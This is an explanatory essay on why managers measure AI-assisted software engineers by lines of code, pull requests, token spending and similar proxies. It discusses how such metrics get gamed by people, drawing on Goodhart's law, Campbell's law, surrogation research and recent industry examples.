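# Output and Usage Metrics in AI-Assisted Engineering Teams: Why Managers Rely on Them and How They Change the Work

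## Engineering work, AI tools and the problem of measuring them

Companies use output and usage metrics to judge the work of software engineers. An output metric counts what someone produces, such as lines of code or finished changes to a product. A usage metric tracks how much someone uses artificial intelligence (AI), such as the number of questions they ask an AI tool or the money they spend on it. Companies have counted lines of code for decades, largely because it takes almost no effort, but counting AI use is newer. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 at least one large software company, Salesforce, had set minimum monthly targets for spending on AI. Companies pay engineers for software that works and that somebody wants, and neither kind of metric measures that directly.

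### An engineer's week

Writing code takes up less of a developer's time than most outsiders expect. In the summer of 2024, Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 Microsoft developers how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities in the previous week (*Time Warp*, 2025). Meetings and other communication took about 12%, writing new code about 11%, debugging (finding and removing faults) 9%, designing new systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. The rest was divided among smaller activities such as customer support, security rules, tests, documentation and mentoring. The shares appear to be medians, so they don't add up to a whole week. They are also somewhat uncertain, because only 8% of invited developers completed the survey and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive at the time.

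Other surveys give similar figures. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two, by the research firm IDC and the software company Atlassian, in which coding takes up 16% of the week. The share depends a good deal on what counts as coding. The paper also cites a study with a figure above 60%, but that figure includes debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

Engineers on a team keep their code in a repository, a shared store that records every change and its author. An engineer saves work there as commits, each a small bundle of edits. To get those edits into the product, the engineer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code. Colleagues read it, ask for corrections and then merge it. The software logs these steps, so a company can count commits, lines of code and pull requests without asking anyone, but the rest of an engineer's work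 leaves fewer records.

| Part of the work | What a company can easily count | What leaves no count |
|---|---|---|
| Design: deciding what to build and how the parts fit | Design documents, if people write them | The bad idea that the team dropped in time |
| Writing code | Lines, commits, pull requests | Whether anybody needed the code |
| Review | Comments, approvals, waiting time | How carefully the reviewer read |
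| Fixing failures | Fault reports closed, minutes of outage | Three days of searching for a one-line repair |
| Maintenance: updating, tidying, deleting | Commits, often small ones | The failures that never happened |
| Helping colleagues | Almost nothing | An hour that saves somebody else a week |

Code review is hard to measure because the reviewer's effort goes into a change credited to someone else. Nobody seems to know how much time it takes. *The End of Code Review* (2026) puts it at 10 to 15% of working hours at large organisations, two or three times the Microsoft share. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites an older estimate of 6.4 hours a week and adds, based on its authors' industry experience, that managers often treat review as unavoidable overhead and leave it out of their plans.

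### Assistants, agents and tokens

An AI assistant is a program built on a language model that answers questions or drafts text and code on request. The engineer reads the answer and decides what to do with it. A coding agent carries out a programming task over many steps. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) distinguishes the two by what happens after the request, when the agent can inspect a project, edit files, run tests and revise its own work.

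Both kinds of tool read and write text in small units called tokens, often a few letters or a short word. The firm that supplies the model logs and bills for the tokens going in and out, including those from exchanges that produce nothing useful. Agarwal and colleagues studied coding agents at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, and found that the median call to a model sent about 400 times as many tokens as came back. An agent resends its accumulated context, such as the files it has read and the conversation so far, at every turn, so a long session uses far more tokens than a short one, regardless of what it produces.

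These tools have moved engineers' time from writing code towards checking it. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers on the same topics in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. In the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and 2% said they spent more. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks on which engineers reported spending more time on average. Vella and Blincoe propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for the work that replaces writing code, which consists of directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it. These findings are engineers' perceptions, from a sample that leaned heavily towards New Zealand, and the most common tools at the time were GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. Agents have since taken over much more of the code writing.

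By 2026, people commonly described code as abundant. Alenezi (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, argues that the limit on software quality has moved from producing code to specifying what is wanted, controlling the overall structure and verifying the result. Some figures fit this argument. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which the use of autonomous agents was associated with increases of 180% in commits, 50% at the project level and 30% in releases. Most of the extra code had not turned into extra product. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, showing that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

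Some people dispute that checking code has to remain so much work. *The End of Code Review* argues that agents can now review code too, and that people who insist on reading every change are creating the next bottleneck. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026), by a researcher at Google, agrees that human review is the bottleneck, but proposes that the agent supply a mathematical proof that its program satisfies a short specification, and that a small trusted program check the proof. Either approach might work, but somebody still has to write the specification, and a program that perfectly satisfies the wrong one is no use to the customer. Faster coding seems to help least with deciding what to build.

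### One change, three numbers

Suppose that customers of an online shop complain that the checkout page rejects valid discount codes. An engineer describes the fault to a coding agent, which reads the relevant files, tries two repairs and runs the tests. The agent uses 3 million tokens, and that count is a usage metric. The engineer reads the result, discards half of it and opens a pull request of 40 lines, which a colleague reviews and merges. The number of merged pull requests, here one, and the number of lines are output metrics (some companies say "throughput"). Over the next two weeks, complaints fall from thirty a day to none. The number of complaints is an outcome metric, a measure of the result the firm wants.

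Tokens and merged changes are proxies here, measurable quantities that stand in for something people value but find hard to measure. They can easily fail to reflect it. For example, a second engineer might get the same complaint, talk to the marketing department and discover that someone typed in the wrong expiry date. One email would fix the problem, and the customers would be just as happy, but the engineer would have used no tokens and merged no code.

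The two proxies are also only weakly related to each other. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks and found that in weeks when engineers used twice their usual number of tokens, they made only about 10% more commits. In weeks when they used a newly released model, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. The engineers chose how much to use the agents, so these findings are correlational, and commits are a rough measure of work. The link may also be weak partly because some tokens went to useful work that doesn't produce commits. In a separate staff survey, technical employees reported using the agents for something other than coding, such as analysis, research or planning, in 89% of their evaluations.

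Outcome metrics also have problems. Complaints might have stopped because a sale ended rather than because of a repair. Five people may have contributed to the repair, and the effect of a better design may take a year to show.

### What the manager cannot see

An employment contract doesn't list the tasks the employee will do. InformIT's *The Intended Uses of Performance Measurement in Organizations*, an excerpt from a book by Robert Austin, explains why this causes trouble. The employee agrees to act on the employer's behalf within broad limits, since neither of them knows beforehand what the work will require. While doing the job, the employee learns things the employer doesn't know, which makes it hard for the employer to tell whether the employee has kept to the agreement and leaves room for the employee to take advantage.

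Engineering work is very hard to measure. A manager sees the pull requests, the calendar and the token bill, but not the afternoon an engineer spent ruling out a plausible explanation that turned out to be wrong. Often the manager couldn't judge that work even if it were visible. Managers still have to decide whom to promote at the end of the year, and one who refuses to look at numbers will have to use another proxy, perhaps who speaks well in meetings.

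Tying rewards to a measure is meant to align employees' interests with their employer's. Austin objects that the direction of effort matters as well as the amount. For example, staff at an employment office can interview job seekers diligently, but the interviews achieve nothing of value if nobody contacts employers. Economists have formally modeled how strongly to tie rewards to a measure that captures only part of the work, and less formal warnings about such measures date back around fifty years.

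### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Economists define money in several ways, and each bank picked a definition that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns were worst for the definitions the banks had picked. That year the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

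*Goodhart's law*, Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry on the subject, describes the law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Some later evidence was consistent with it. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites a comparison of developed economies in which the money measure each country targeted behaved differently from the measures it did not target. Goodhart's entry also notes that people under a target change their behaviour to meet it, and adds a point that people tend to forget. The authorities who set the target also want to announce a success, so they may ignore it when they notice someone massaging the figures.

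The version most people know is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities. A target here is a level of a metric that people are expected to reach, with consequences if they do or don't. Strathern's wording is catchier than Goodhart's and more absolute, since Goodhart said "tend to". Neither sentence includes an estimate of how fast or how far a measure degrades.

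The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell made a similar point slightly earlier, in a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that he presented at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. He wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these "pessimistic laws" and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

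Pressure to raise a metric can make the metric inaccurate and can also harm the work it measures. Campbell's police example shows both. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes that they solved. Officers could make the rate inaccurate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also undermine justice by rewarding a burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to other burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Similarly, an engineer who splits one change into five pull requests makes the count less accurate. An engineer who stops reviewing colleagues' code to have more time for pull requests harms the work itself, which is worse for the firm. Raising a metric by actions that do not serve its purpose is usually called gaming.

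### Using a number to learn and using it to reward

Campbell noticed that people in Chicago distrusted the voting figures, which had elaborate safeguards, and trusted the census, which had few. He thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power. Until recently, hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions, so nobody had much reason to tamper with it.

Austin makes the same distinction inside organisations. Motivational measurement is meant to change how the people being measured behave. Informational measurement is meant to help managers understand and improve the work, and it should leave behaviour unchanged because the figures are most accurate when people act as if they weren't being measured. The two aims can be incompatible, and Austin warns that forcing them together causes problems.

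At JetBrains, an engineer's total token count over five weeks was a fairly stable guide to who used the agents most, so a manager could use it to predict which engineers will need the largest AI budget. If the manager then publishes a ranking, as some companies did with their token leaderboards, engineers have a reason to run the agents just to raise their position, and the count becomes a less reliable basis for next year's budget.

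The uses are hard to keep apart in practice. Behn, in *Why Measure Performance?*, lists eight purposes for which managers in government measure performance, including to control, budget, motivate and learn, and finds no single measure that suits all eight. He also points out that figures can always be used for evaluation, even if nobody collected them for that purpose. Engineers know this, so they will believe a promise that a dashboard is "only for information" only as far as they trust the person making it. O'Reilly's *Purely Informational Measurement*, another chapter of Austin's book, quotes someone named Tilford, who would have loved to separate measurement from motivation, as saying, "I don't know the answer to that. I wish I did." Campbell suggested using such research to judge policies instead of individuals. For an engineering manager, that would mean asking whether a new agent helps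 the team rather than who used it most.

Many managers will still want to judge individuals. They then face a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. They have to establish why they need a number at all, then choose what to count, and then decide how much pay or standing should depend on it. Next, they choose whether to rank engineers against each other or set a minimum that everyone must reach. Once the metric is in use, somebody has to check whether higher numbers have brought more value, and watch how the metric affects the tasks engineers are given and their reasons for caring about them. Finally, managers have to decide when to change or withdraw the metric.

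## Why managers reach for output and usage numbers

A manager can judge engineers without counting anything, by reading their work and asking their colleagues, and most organisations assess employees in roughly this way. Managers have several reasons to prefer counting merged changes or tokens, but the evidence for those reasons is uneven. A few executives have publicly explained why they want engineers to use a lot of AI. The managers under them have said much less, so most accounts of their motives are inferences from research on other workplaces.

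### The trouble with opinions

Supervisors tend to give nearly everyone a good rating. A 1988 *Journal of Finance* article, quoted by Econlib, gives figures that Medoff and Abraham collected at two companies. In one, 0.2% of 4,788 employees got the lowest rating, while 94.5% got "Good" or "Outstanding". In the other, none of the 2,841 employees got either of the two lowest ratings. These figures are old, but *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) reports the same pattern across published studies of other firms. On five-point scales, supervisors hardly use the bottom two grades, and they give the largest group of people the middle grade or the one above it. A manager who has to promote one engineer out of ten learns little from a list on which nearly everyone is rated good.

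Kindness is part of the reason managers reach for these numbers. In an experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka, people rated online workers using imperfect but objective evidence of how well each had done a task. The raters were substantially too generous when they knew their rating would decide the worker's bonus.

A rating also depends on who gives it. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, studied a Scandinavian service firm with about 13,000 employees. Moving a worker to a supervisor whose ratings were one standard deviation higher (roughly, higher than those of five supervisors in six) raised the worker's rating by about 30%. One year under one of the highest raters instead of one of the lowest increased a worker's total earnings at the firm by 6 to 12% of a year's pay. Some of this may be unfair, but Frederiksen and colleagues conclude that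 the differences came mostly from real managerial ability. The high raters' teams also did better on objective measures, and the firm paid the high raters themselves more. A company that replaces ratings with a count to remove the supervisor's influence may also lose useful information.

Other patterns in supervisors' ratings are harder to defend. The American Accounting Association's *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications* summarises a study in which supervisors gave higher ratings to people they had worked with for longer, and lower ratings to people whose age differed more from their own. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel argue that firms respond to favouritism by tying pay less closely to performance and by adopting bureaucratic rules for rewards, even though everyone knows the rules will sometimes give the wrong answer. In *A Theory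 of "Yes Men"* (1993), Prendergast argues that employees also have a reason to echo the opinions of the person who rates them, whereas agreeing with a manager does not change an engineer's token count.

Subjective assessment also gives the employer room to cheat. A company can promise a bonus for good work and then say that the work wasn't good, and no outsider can easily prove otherwise. Gibbons (1998), in *Incentives in Organizations*, summarises models that treat subjective assessment as a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with each other repeatedly. In these models, the company keeps its word because employees would otherwise stop believing its promises. This presumably works less well when people expect layoffs, which makes a number that anyone can check more attractive to both sides.

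Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that more accurate objective measures can lead a firm to put more weight on opinion. Better measures make the relationship with the employee more valuable to the firm, so it has less to gain from breaking a promise. But this result depends on the objective measure becoming more accurate, which counting tokens doesn't achieve.

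Companies might also have an AI model do the rating. Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500, and to give the lowest grade to the worst fifth. It gave that grade to only one person, or 0.2% of them. When it rated five executives at a time, the share rose to 0.8%. But when it rated the online workers using the evidence from the experiment, it showed no leniency and was much more accurate than the human raters. So even an impartial rater needs good evidence of performance. Tokens and merged changes are easy to check, but they are much weaker evidence than a score on a well-defined task.

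### Managers have bosses too

At the Scandinavian firm, managers divided a pot of money for raises and bonuses among 10 to 15 people. They could ask for a bigger pot by arguing that their unit had outperformed another. To make that case, they needed evidence that people higher up would accept, and a chart is more persuasive than saying "my team has become much better at design."

Spending on AI adds to the pressure, because someone will eventually ask what the company got for the money it budgeted for coding agents. A rising token count shows that engineers are using what the company pays for. It doesn't show a return, because more tokens also mean a higher bill.

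The largest technology companies have a similar problem with their investors. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at close to $700 billion, up from just under $400 billion the year before. Investors want to know whether anyone needs all that computing power. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, Google has reported token consumption on its quarterly earnings calls as a sign of growing adoption. The figures looked bigger because they included reasoning tokens, the text that a model generates while working through a problem.

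There isn't much evidence that these companies push their own staff to use AI in order to make demand look stronger. Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that he did not think the big technology companies provided more of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue than one would expect from firms full of programmers. Managers with AI budgets very likely want something to show for the money, though that is also an inference.

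### Fast counts and slow results

Suppose an engineer redesigns the payment system in October to prevent failures during next summer's sales, and the manager writes performance reviews in December. The token count for the redesign was available the same afternoon, but nobody will know for months whether the redesign worked.

*Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022) lists software among the products whose quality often becomes visible only long after the firm has to pay the worker. The paper gives this delay as a reason firms resort to subjective ratings. The delay also makes output and usage metrics appealing to managers who distrust such ratings.

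The eventual results usually come from several people's work. Prendergast (1999), in *Paying for performance*, notes that rewards for measured performance work well in jobs where one good measure captures most of the work, such as riding racehorses or fitting car windscreens. Most jobs have no such measure. A company can reward a whole group instead, but then each member has less reason to make an effort. Prendergast imagines a profit-sharing scheme at a firm with a million employees, where someone who has an idea worth $100,000 gets 10 cents of it. There is evidence of this in smaller groups too. Doctors who shared the revenue from all their patients worked fewer hours than doctors who kept more of what they earned.

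An engineering team of eight has a milder version of this problem, since each engineer would still get an eighth. But the manager may have only one promotion to give, and can't tell from a fall in customer complaints which of the eight deserves it. Tokens and pull requests are easier to use because they can be traced to individual engineers. Relying on such measures has misled companies before. Prendergast mentions that AT&T once rewarded programmers for the number of lines they wrote, and the programs became much longer than necessary.

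*Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) gives a similar explanation for the recent interest in tokens. Tokenmaxxing means using as many AI tokens as possible, often to look productive or committed to AI. Conaway, who writes for DORA, a research programme on software teams, argues that an industry that struggles to measure the value of something new will fall back on whatever is easiest to count. This is a researcher's interpretation, not managers' own account, but it fits the history of lines of code.

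### What executives have asked for

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he could imagine giving every engineer an annual token budget worth about half of their base pay, "so that they could be amplified 10 times". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that a few days later Huang said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer who earned $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens, though he did not explain why half was the right amount.

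Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". Bosworth called this "easy money" and added, "Keep doing it. No limit."

If Bosworth's claim is right, the engineer costs twice as much and produces five to ten times as much, which gives the company two and a half to five times as much work per dollar. But this is one engineer, whom Bosworth picked because he was the best, and nobody outside Meta knows how Bosworth measured his productivity. The Decoder notes that no one has published hard numbers to support either executive. The JetBrains figures show a much smaller gain, about 10% more commits for twice the tokens. Bosworth's claim and the JetBrains figures could both be true if a few people get enormous gains and most get small ones. In that case, telling everyone to spend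 like the best engineer would waste a lot of money.

Both men have a stake in AI adoption. Nvidia sells the chips that much of the world's AI runs on, and as Roytburg points out, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are heavily invested in the technology they encourage their employees to use. The executives may still believe what they say, and that belief may be why they invested so much.

At Meta, too, chief people officer Janelle Gale told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. In January 2026 the company overhauled its performance reviews to offer the highest performers bonuses of more than 200%. Gale's phrase refers to impact rather than usage, but impact is hard to document. According to Munis, Meta reportedly had an official dashboard of token use aimed at software engineers, and a manager who had to show AI-driven impact for a dozen people on a short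 deadline would probably look at it.

Such statements also put pressure on managers at other companies. Conaway reports that some technology leaders defend token leaderboards as a way to force developers to change their thinking, because they believe the company's survival depends on it. Even a manager who doubts this has a reason to push for heavy AI use. If it turns out to matter as much as Huang thinks, a manager whose team used little AI will look negligent, while one who pushed for it needlessly will only have made the same mistake as everyone else. This is a guess about motives, but it would explain why a practice can spread faster than the evidence for it.

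### Mistaking the number for the goal

A manager can have all of these reasons and still know that tokens are only a proxy, but some managers lose sight of this over time. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call this surrogation: treating a measure as if it were the thing it was meant to represent. For example, managers at a company that wants satisfied customers may start trying to raise its satisfaction survey score, and make bad decisions wherever the score doesn't reflect how satisfied customers are.

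Surrogation differs from gaming, because a person who games a number knows that it isn't the goal. In two experiments by Choi and colleagues, surrogation was more common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. Pay doesn't fully explain surrogation, because people continued to favour the measure after the incentive was gone, and even when doing so meant giving up some money.

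In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) tested whether pay and company culture affect surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the strategy it represents. Eighty online participants stood in for managers, reading a short business case and making decisions about it. Akinyele randomly assigned each participant either fixed pay or pay for performance, and a fictional company that valued either control or flexibility. Participants on performance pay surrogated significantly more than those on fixed pay. The company's culture made no detectable difference, but with around twenty people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

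Rewards may not be necessary. Roland Berger's *Making your numbers*, an interview with Tayler, one of the researchers who named the problem, describes later work in which people focused on a number once they understood that someone was collecting it, although nothing depended on it. If that holds for engineering, a dashboard can change what a manager pays attention to before anyone attaches a bonus to it.

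Using several measures is one way to weaken the effect, and researchers have found others. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) reported that managers surrogated less when they had helped to select the strategy. Taking part in the discussion without having a say in the choice did not reliably help. Thinking harder may also help. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, a brain-scanning experiment, greater brain activity and slower answers were correlated with less surrogation, but this doesn't prove that slowing down reduces it.

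These experiments were about business strategy, not AI tools, so applying them to token counts requires a small inference. For example, a director who wants engineers to get better at building software with AI might pick token use as a rough sign of progress. A year later, the monthly meeting could be about which teams are below average, and the manager of a team that has found a way to do the same work with half the tokens could have to justify its low count.

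### When counting AI use makes sense

There is still a reasonable case for usage metrics, because engineers may not take the time to learn a new tool on their own. Suppose an engineer needs 20 hours to learn to use a coding agent well, after which it saves two hours a week. The engineer would recover that time in ten weeks, but one with a deadline on Friday may never begin. Luria told Roytburg that people are "rigid in how they do things" and that most won't try something new without an incentive. Voluntary adoption was low, for instance, at a medical-device firm that tested a usage quota. Conaway cites a DORA survey in which about 30% of developers trusted AI output only "a little" or "not at all", and says that a company can't benefit from a tool its teams don't use.

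Engineers also learn from each other's experiments. Suppose one engineer spends five hours finding a reliable way to get an agent to update old tests, and the method saves each of the ten people on the team one hour. The team saves ten hours for the five spent, but the engineer who ran the experiment loses four. People in that position will experiment less than the firm would like, so the firm may have reason to reward them. A usage count can help the firm find them. Conaway suggests that the heaviest users may have developed unusually good ways of working and could teach their colleagues, although a high count may equally come from an agent that someone left running overnight.

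The weakest part of the case for usage metrics is the idea that early use predicts later gains. Usage may well correlate with outcomes, as Amazon believes, but the reason may be that good engineers pick up new tools sooner. If so, making the others use more tokens would raise the count without making them any better.

The case holds best when few people use the tool voluntarily, little depends on the number and the push is temporary. If most engineers already use agents every day, a higher count mainly means more tokens per task. If reviews depend on the count, engineers have a reason to inflate it. Conaway has seen reports of developers running agents on nonsense projects to stay above the company average, and of others keeping their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead of colleagues, which undoes the benefit of shared experiments. Once people have learned the tool, an incentive to learn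 it has no purpose.

It also matters why people aren't using the tool. An engineer who has never tried a coding agent may need only encouragement. Another may have tried one for a month on an old, badly documented system, found that it broke things, and gone back to working by hand. A dashboard would show both as low users, but the second would be right to ignore pressure to use the tool until it improved. A manager can find out why each engineer isn't using it by asking.

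Conaway thinks the harms of token leaderboards largely outweigh the benefits, and considers individual scores harmful and company-wide totals meaningless. Conaway proposes counting tokens by team, application or type of work instead. That would let a manager see where people are adopting AI without giving any one engineer much reason to inflate the number.

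## Choosing what to count

A manager's choice of metric affects the work because people tend to deliver whatever the manager asks for. In *Goals and Performance in Computer Programming* (1974), Gerald Weinberg and Edward Schulman gave five programming teams the same task but a different goal each, such as finishing quickly or using little memory. They then ranked every team on all five goals, with 1 as the best.

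| The team's goal | Programming time | Number of statements | Memory used | Readable program | Readable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least programming time | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Fewest statements | 2–3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Least memory | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Most readable program | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Most readable output | 2–3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Four teams came first on their own goal, and the team that aimed for a readable program came second. If the ranks had been random, a result this strong would turn up roughly once in 150 experiments. The teams did worse on goals they had not been given. The fastest team wrote the least readable program, and the team with the most readable output wrote the longest program and used the most memory. With only one team per goal, some of these differences may be due to who was on which team.

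Managers now choose from a different list, though lines of code are still on it.

| Metric | What it captures | What it misses | A cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | The volume of code | Whether anyone needed it | Write the same thing at greater length |
| Merged pull requests | Changes that a colleague accepted | The size and value of each change | Split one change into several |
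| Share of code written by AI | How far AI has spread into daily coding | Whether the AI helped | Have the agent write long code |
| Tokens or spending | How much the AI tools ran | What came of it | Leave an agent running |
| Delivery measures | The speed and stability of releases | Whether customers wanted them | Release trivial changes |
| Surveys of engineers | Frustration, waiting, satisfaction | Anything engineers misjudge | Tick a better box |
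| Outcome metrics | The result the firm wants | Who brought it about | Define failure more narrowly |

### Lines of code, from IBM to coding agents

In the 1970s, Walston and Felix at IBM measured productivity as lines of code per hour of work. *Understanding Software Productivity* (Scacchi, 1995) calls theirs the classic study in the area but criticizes it for counting the hours spent on the whole project, not just on coding. Their figures therefore don't show how much of the effort went into the code.

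Researchers also disagreed about which lines to count. A large study at the telecommunications company ITT left out comments and blank lines but included instructions that pull in another file. An Australian study counted only what it called procedural lines. Line counts also depend on the programming language, so a programmer who uses a concise one will look slow next to a colleague who needs five lines for the same job.

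At another IBM division, Albrecht tried to avoid this problem by using function points, a weighted count of things a program does, such as taking inputs, producing outputs and opening files. Across 24 projects between 1974 and 1978, productivity measured in function points tripled. Scacchi doubts that all of the improvement was real. Well-structured code could score more function points than badly structured code that did the same job, and Albrecht didn't explain how he had chosen the weights. Albrecht also ran the department and had supervisors who worked for him collect the data, which gave them a reason to build programs that scored well. Scacchi concludes that the choice of measure largely determines how big an improvement a study finds, even if nothing has improved.

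For decades, a high line count was at least some evidence of effort, because somebody had to write the lines. Scacchi assumed that 10,000 lines cost a company $100,000 to $250,000, or $10 to $25 each. Padding cost less, since copying code is quicker than writing it, but it still took some time and a colleague could often spot it. A coding agent can produce thousands of plausible lines in minutes, so a high count is no longer good evidence of effort. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and similar tools for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* One of them had not written a line of code in six months and had probably submitted more than 100,000.

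At one organisation in the study, AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase. The interviewee who described this couldn't put a value in pounds on the lines but still thought the count was worth watching, "like a canary in a coal mine". In the interviewee's view, a rise should get a manager's attention, but the company shouldn't use the count to manage anyone's performance. When Lyu and colleagues put this approach to 80 other people who build AI agents, about two thirds rated it effective.

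A sudden rise in lines of code might mean that a team has built a large new feature, or that a reviewer will soon receive an unreadable change. Another interviewee said that a week's commits used to contain a few hundred lines but now contain 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started giving up on reading them. Most of the interviewees worked at large technology companies and used agents heavily, so they may have encountered this problem sooner than other engineers will.

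### Merged pull requests

The number of merged pull requests is harder to inflate than lines of code, because another person usually has to accept each request, and colleagues complain when padding wastes their time. The usual way to inflate the count is to split one change into several. This is hard to stop because small changes are easier to review and many teams encourage them.

Coding agents have weakened this check by letting engineers open pull requests faster than their colleagues can read them. Lyu and colleagues heard about one team that had a backlog for this reason. When reviewers start approving changes they haven't read, a merged pull request shows only that someone approved it.

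The count can also rise while developers are doing badly. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) reports that pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, while 78% of developers said they felt burned out.

### AI's share of the code, and its cost

Lyu and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its coding agent, Claude Code, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that the share of code contributions had passed 90% by then. For a whole company, such a figure shows that engineers have changed how they work.

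The share of code written by AI is a poor way to judge an engineer. Suppose someone writes 1,000 lines by hand and gets 1,000 from an agent, so the AI share is 50%. If the agent uses 4,000 lines to do the same job, the share rises to 80%, although the product is no better. An engineer who then spends a day cutting those 4,000 lines back to 1,000 lowers the share again. Older tools that completed a line or two at a time put some limit on the share, but anyone using an agent can bring it close to 100% by having the agent make every edit, even one-word changes.

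Token counts are even easier to inflate, because the engineer doesn't have to merge anything. An agent can run all night and use far more tokens than an engineer could by typing questions to an AI assistant. The employer pays almost all of the cost.

Some companies have tried to connect AI use to results. Conaway suggests tracking the cost per accepted change and the rework rate, which is roughly how much code people soon have to redo. If a team spends $300 on tokens and merges 20 changes, each change costs $15. Tracking this cost rewards thrift, but the team can halve the figure by splitting the same work into 40 changes. Salesforce has introduced "Agentic Work Units", which count the work that AI completes instead of the computing power it uses. This is closer to what the company wants, but somebody still has to decide whether the work was worth doing. The data company Starburst ignores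 token totals and looks mainly at how well its teams deliver software.

### Delivery measures

The best-known delivery measures come from DORA, the research programme that Conaway writes for. There are four:

- Deployment frequency is how often a team releases changes to its users.
- Lead time for changes is how long a change takes to get from a commit to the live product.
- Change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a failure somebody has to fix.
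- Mean time to recovery is the average time it takes to restore service after a failure.

Deployment frequency and lead time measure speed, while the other two measure stability. A team that releases recklessly should look better on speed but worse on stability, so its manager will notice.

The combination works less well against padding. Suppose a team makes 10 releases in a month and 2 of them fail, a failure rate of 20%. It then has an agent prepare 30 harmless settings changes and releases each one separately. The team now has 40 releases and still 2 failures, so its deployment frequency has quadrupled and its failure rate has dropped to 5%. Before agents, preparing and testing 30 pointless changes would have been too tedious for most people.

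Even honestly reported delivery figures measure what a company wants only indirectly. *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* points out that DORA treats its four metrics as proxies for goals such as "elite performance" and satisfied employees, and also recommends small commits to improve those metrics. A manager who then counts small commits is using "a proxy of a proxy of a goal". Delivery figures also don't measure individuals well, because a release often contains several people's work.

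### Asking engineers and waiting for outcomes

System logs can show that a pull request waited three days for review, but not that its author has stopped expecting help from colleagues. A survey can reveal that, although much depends on the question asked.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, asked engineers at the bank BNY Mellon how satisfied they were with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and how much time it saved them. Of the 2,989 who responded, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the answers was only 0.34, so either answer accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied with Copilot although it saved them only about half an hour a week, and more than 100 were neutral or dissatisfied although it saved them at least two hours. A vendor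 would presumably quote the satisfaction figure, while a finance director would ask about the hours.

Chen and colleagues then interviewed 11 developers and found six things that mattered to them: being able to work without asking for help, frustration and mental load, how many tasks they completed, how easily colleagues could review the code, their technical expertise, and their sense of owning the work. Expertise and ownership can take years to change, so a quarterly survey about hours saved would miss those changes.

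Engineers can easily inflate survey scores, with or without coding agents. Honest answers depend on engineers having nothing to gain by lying. BNY Mellon's survey, for instance, was anonymous. If a team's bonus depended on its satisfaction score, all its members would have a reason to report high satisfaction.

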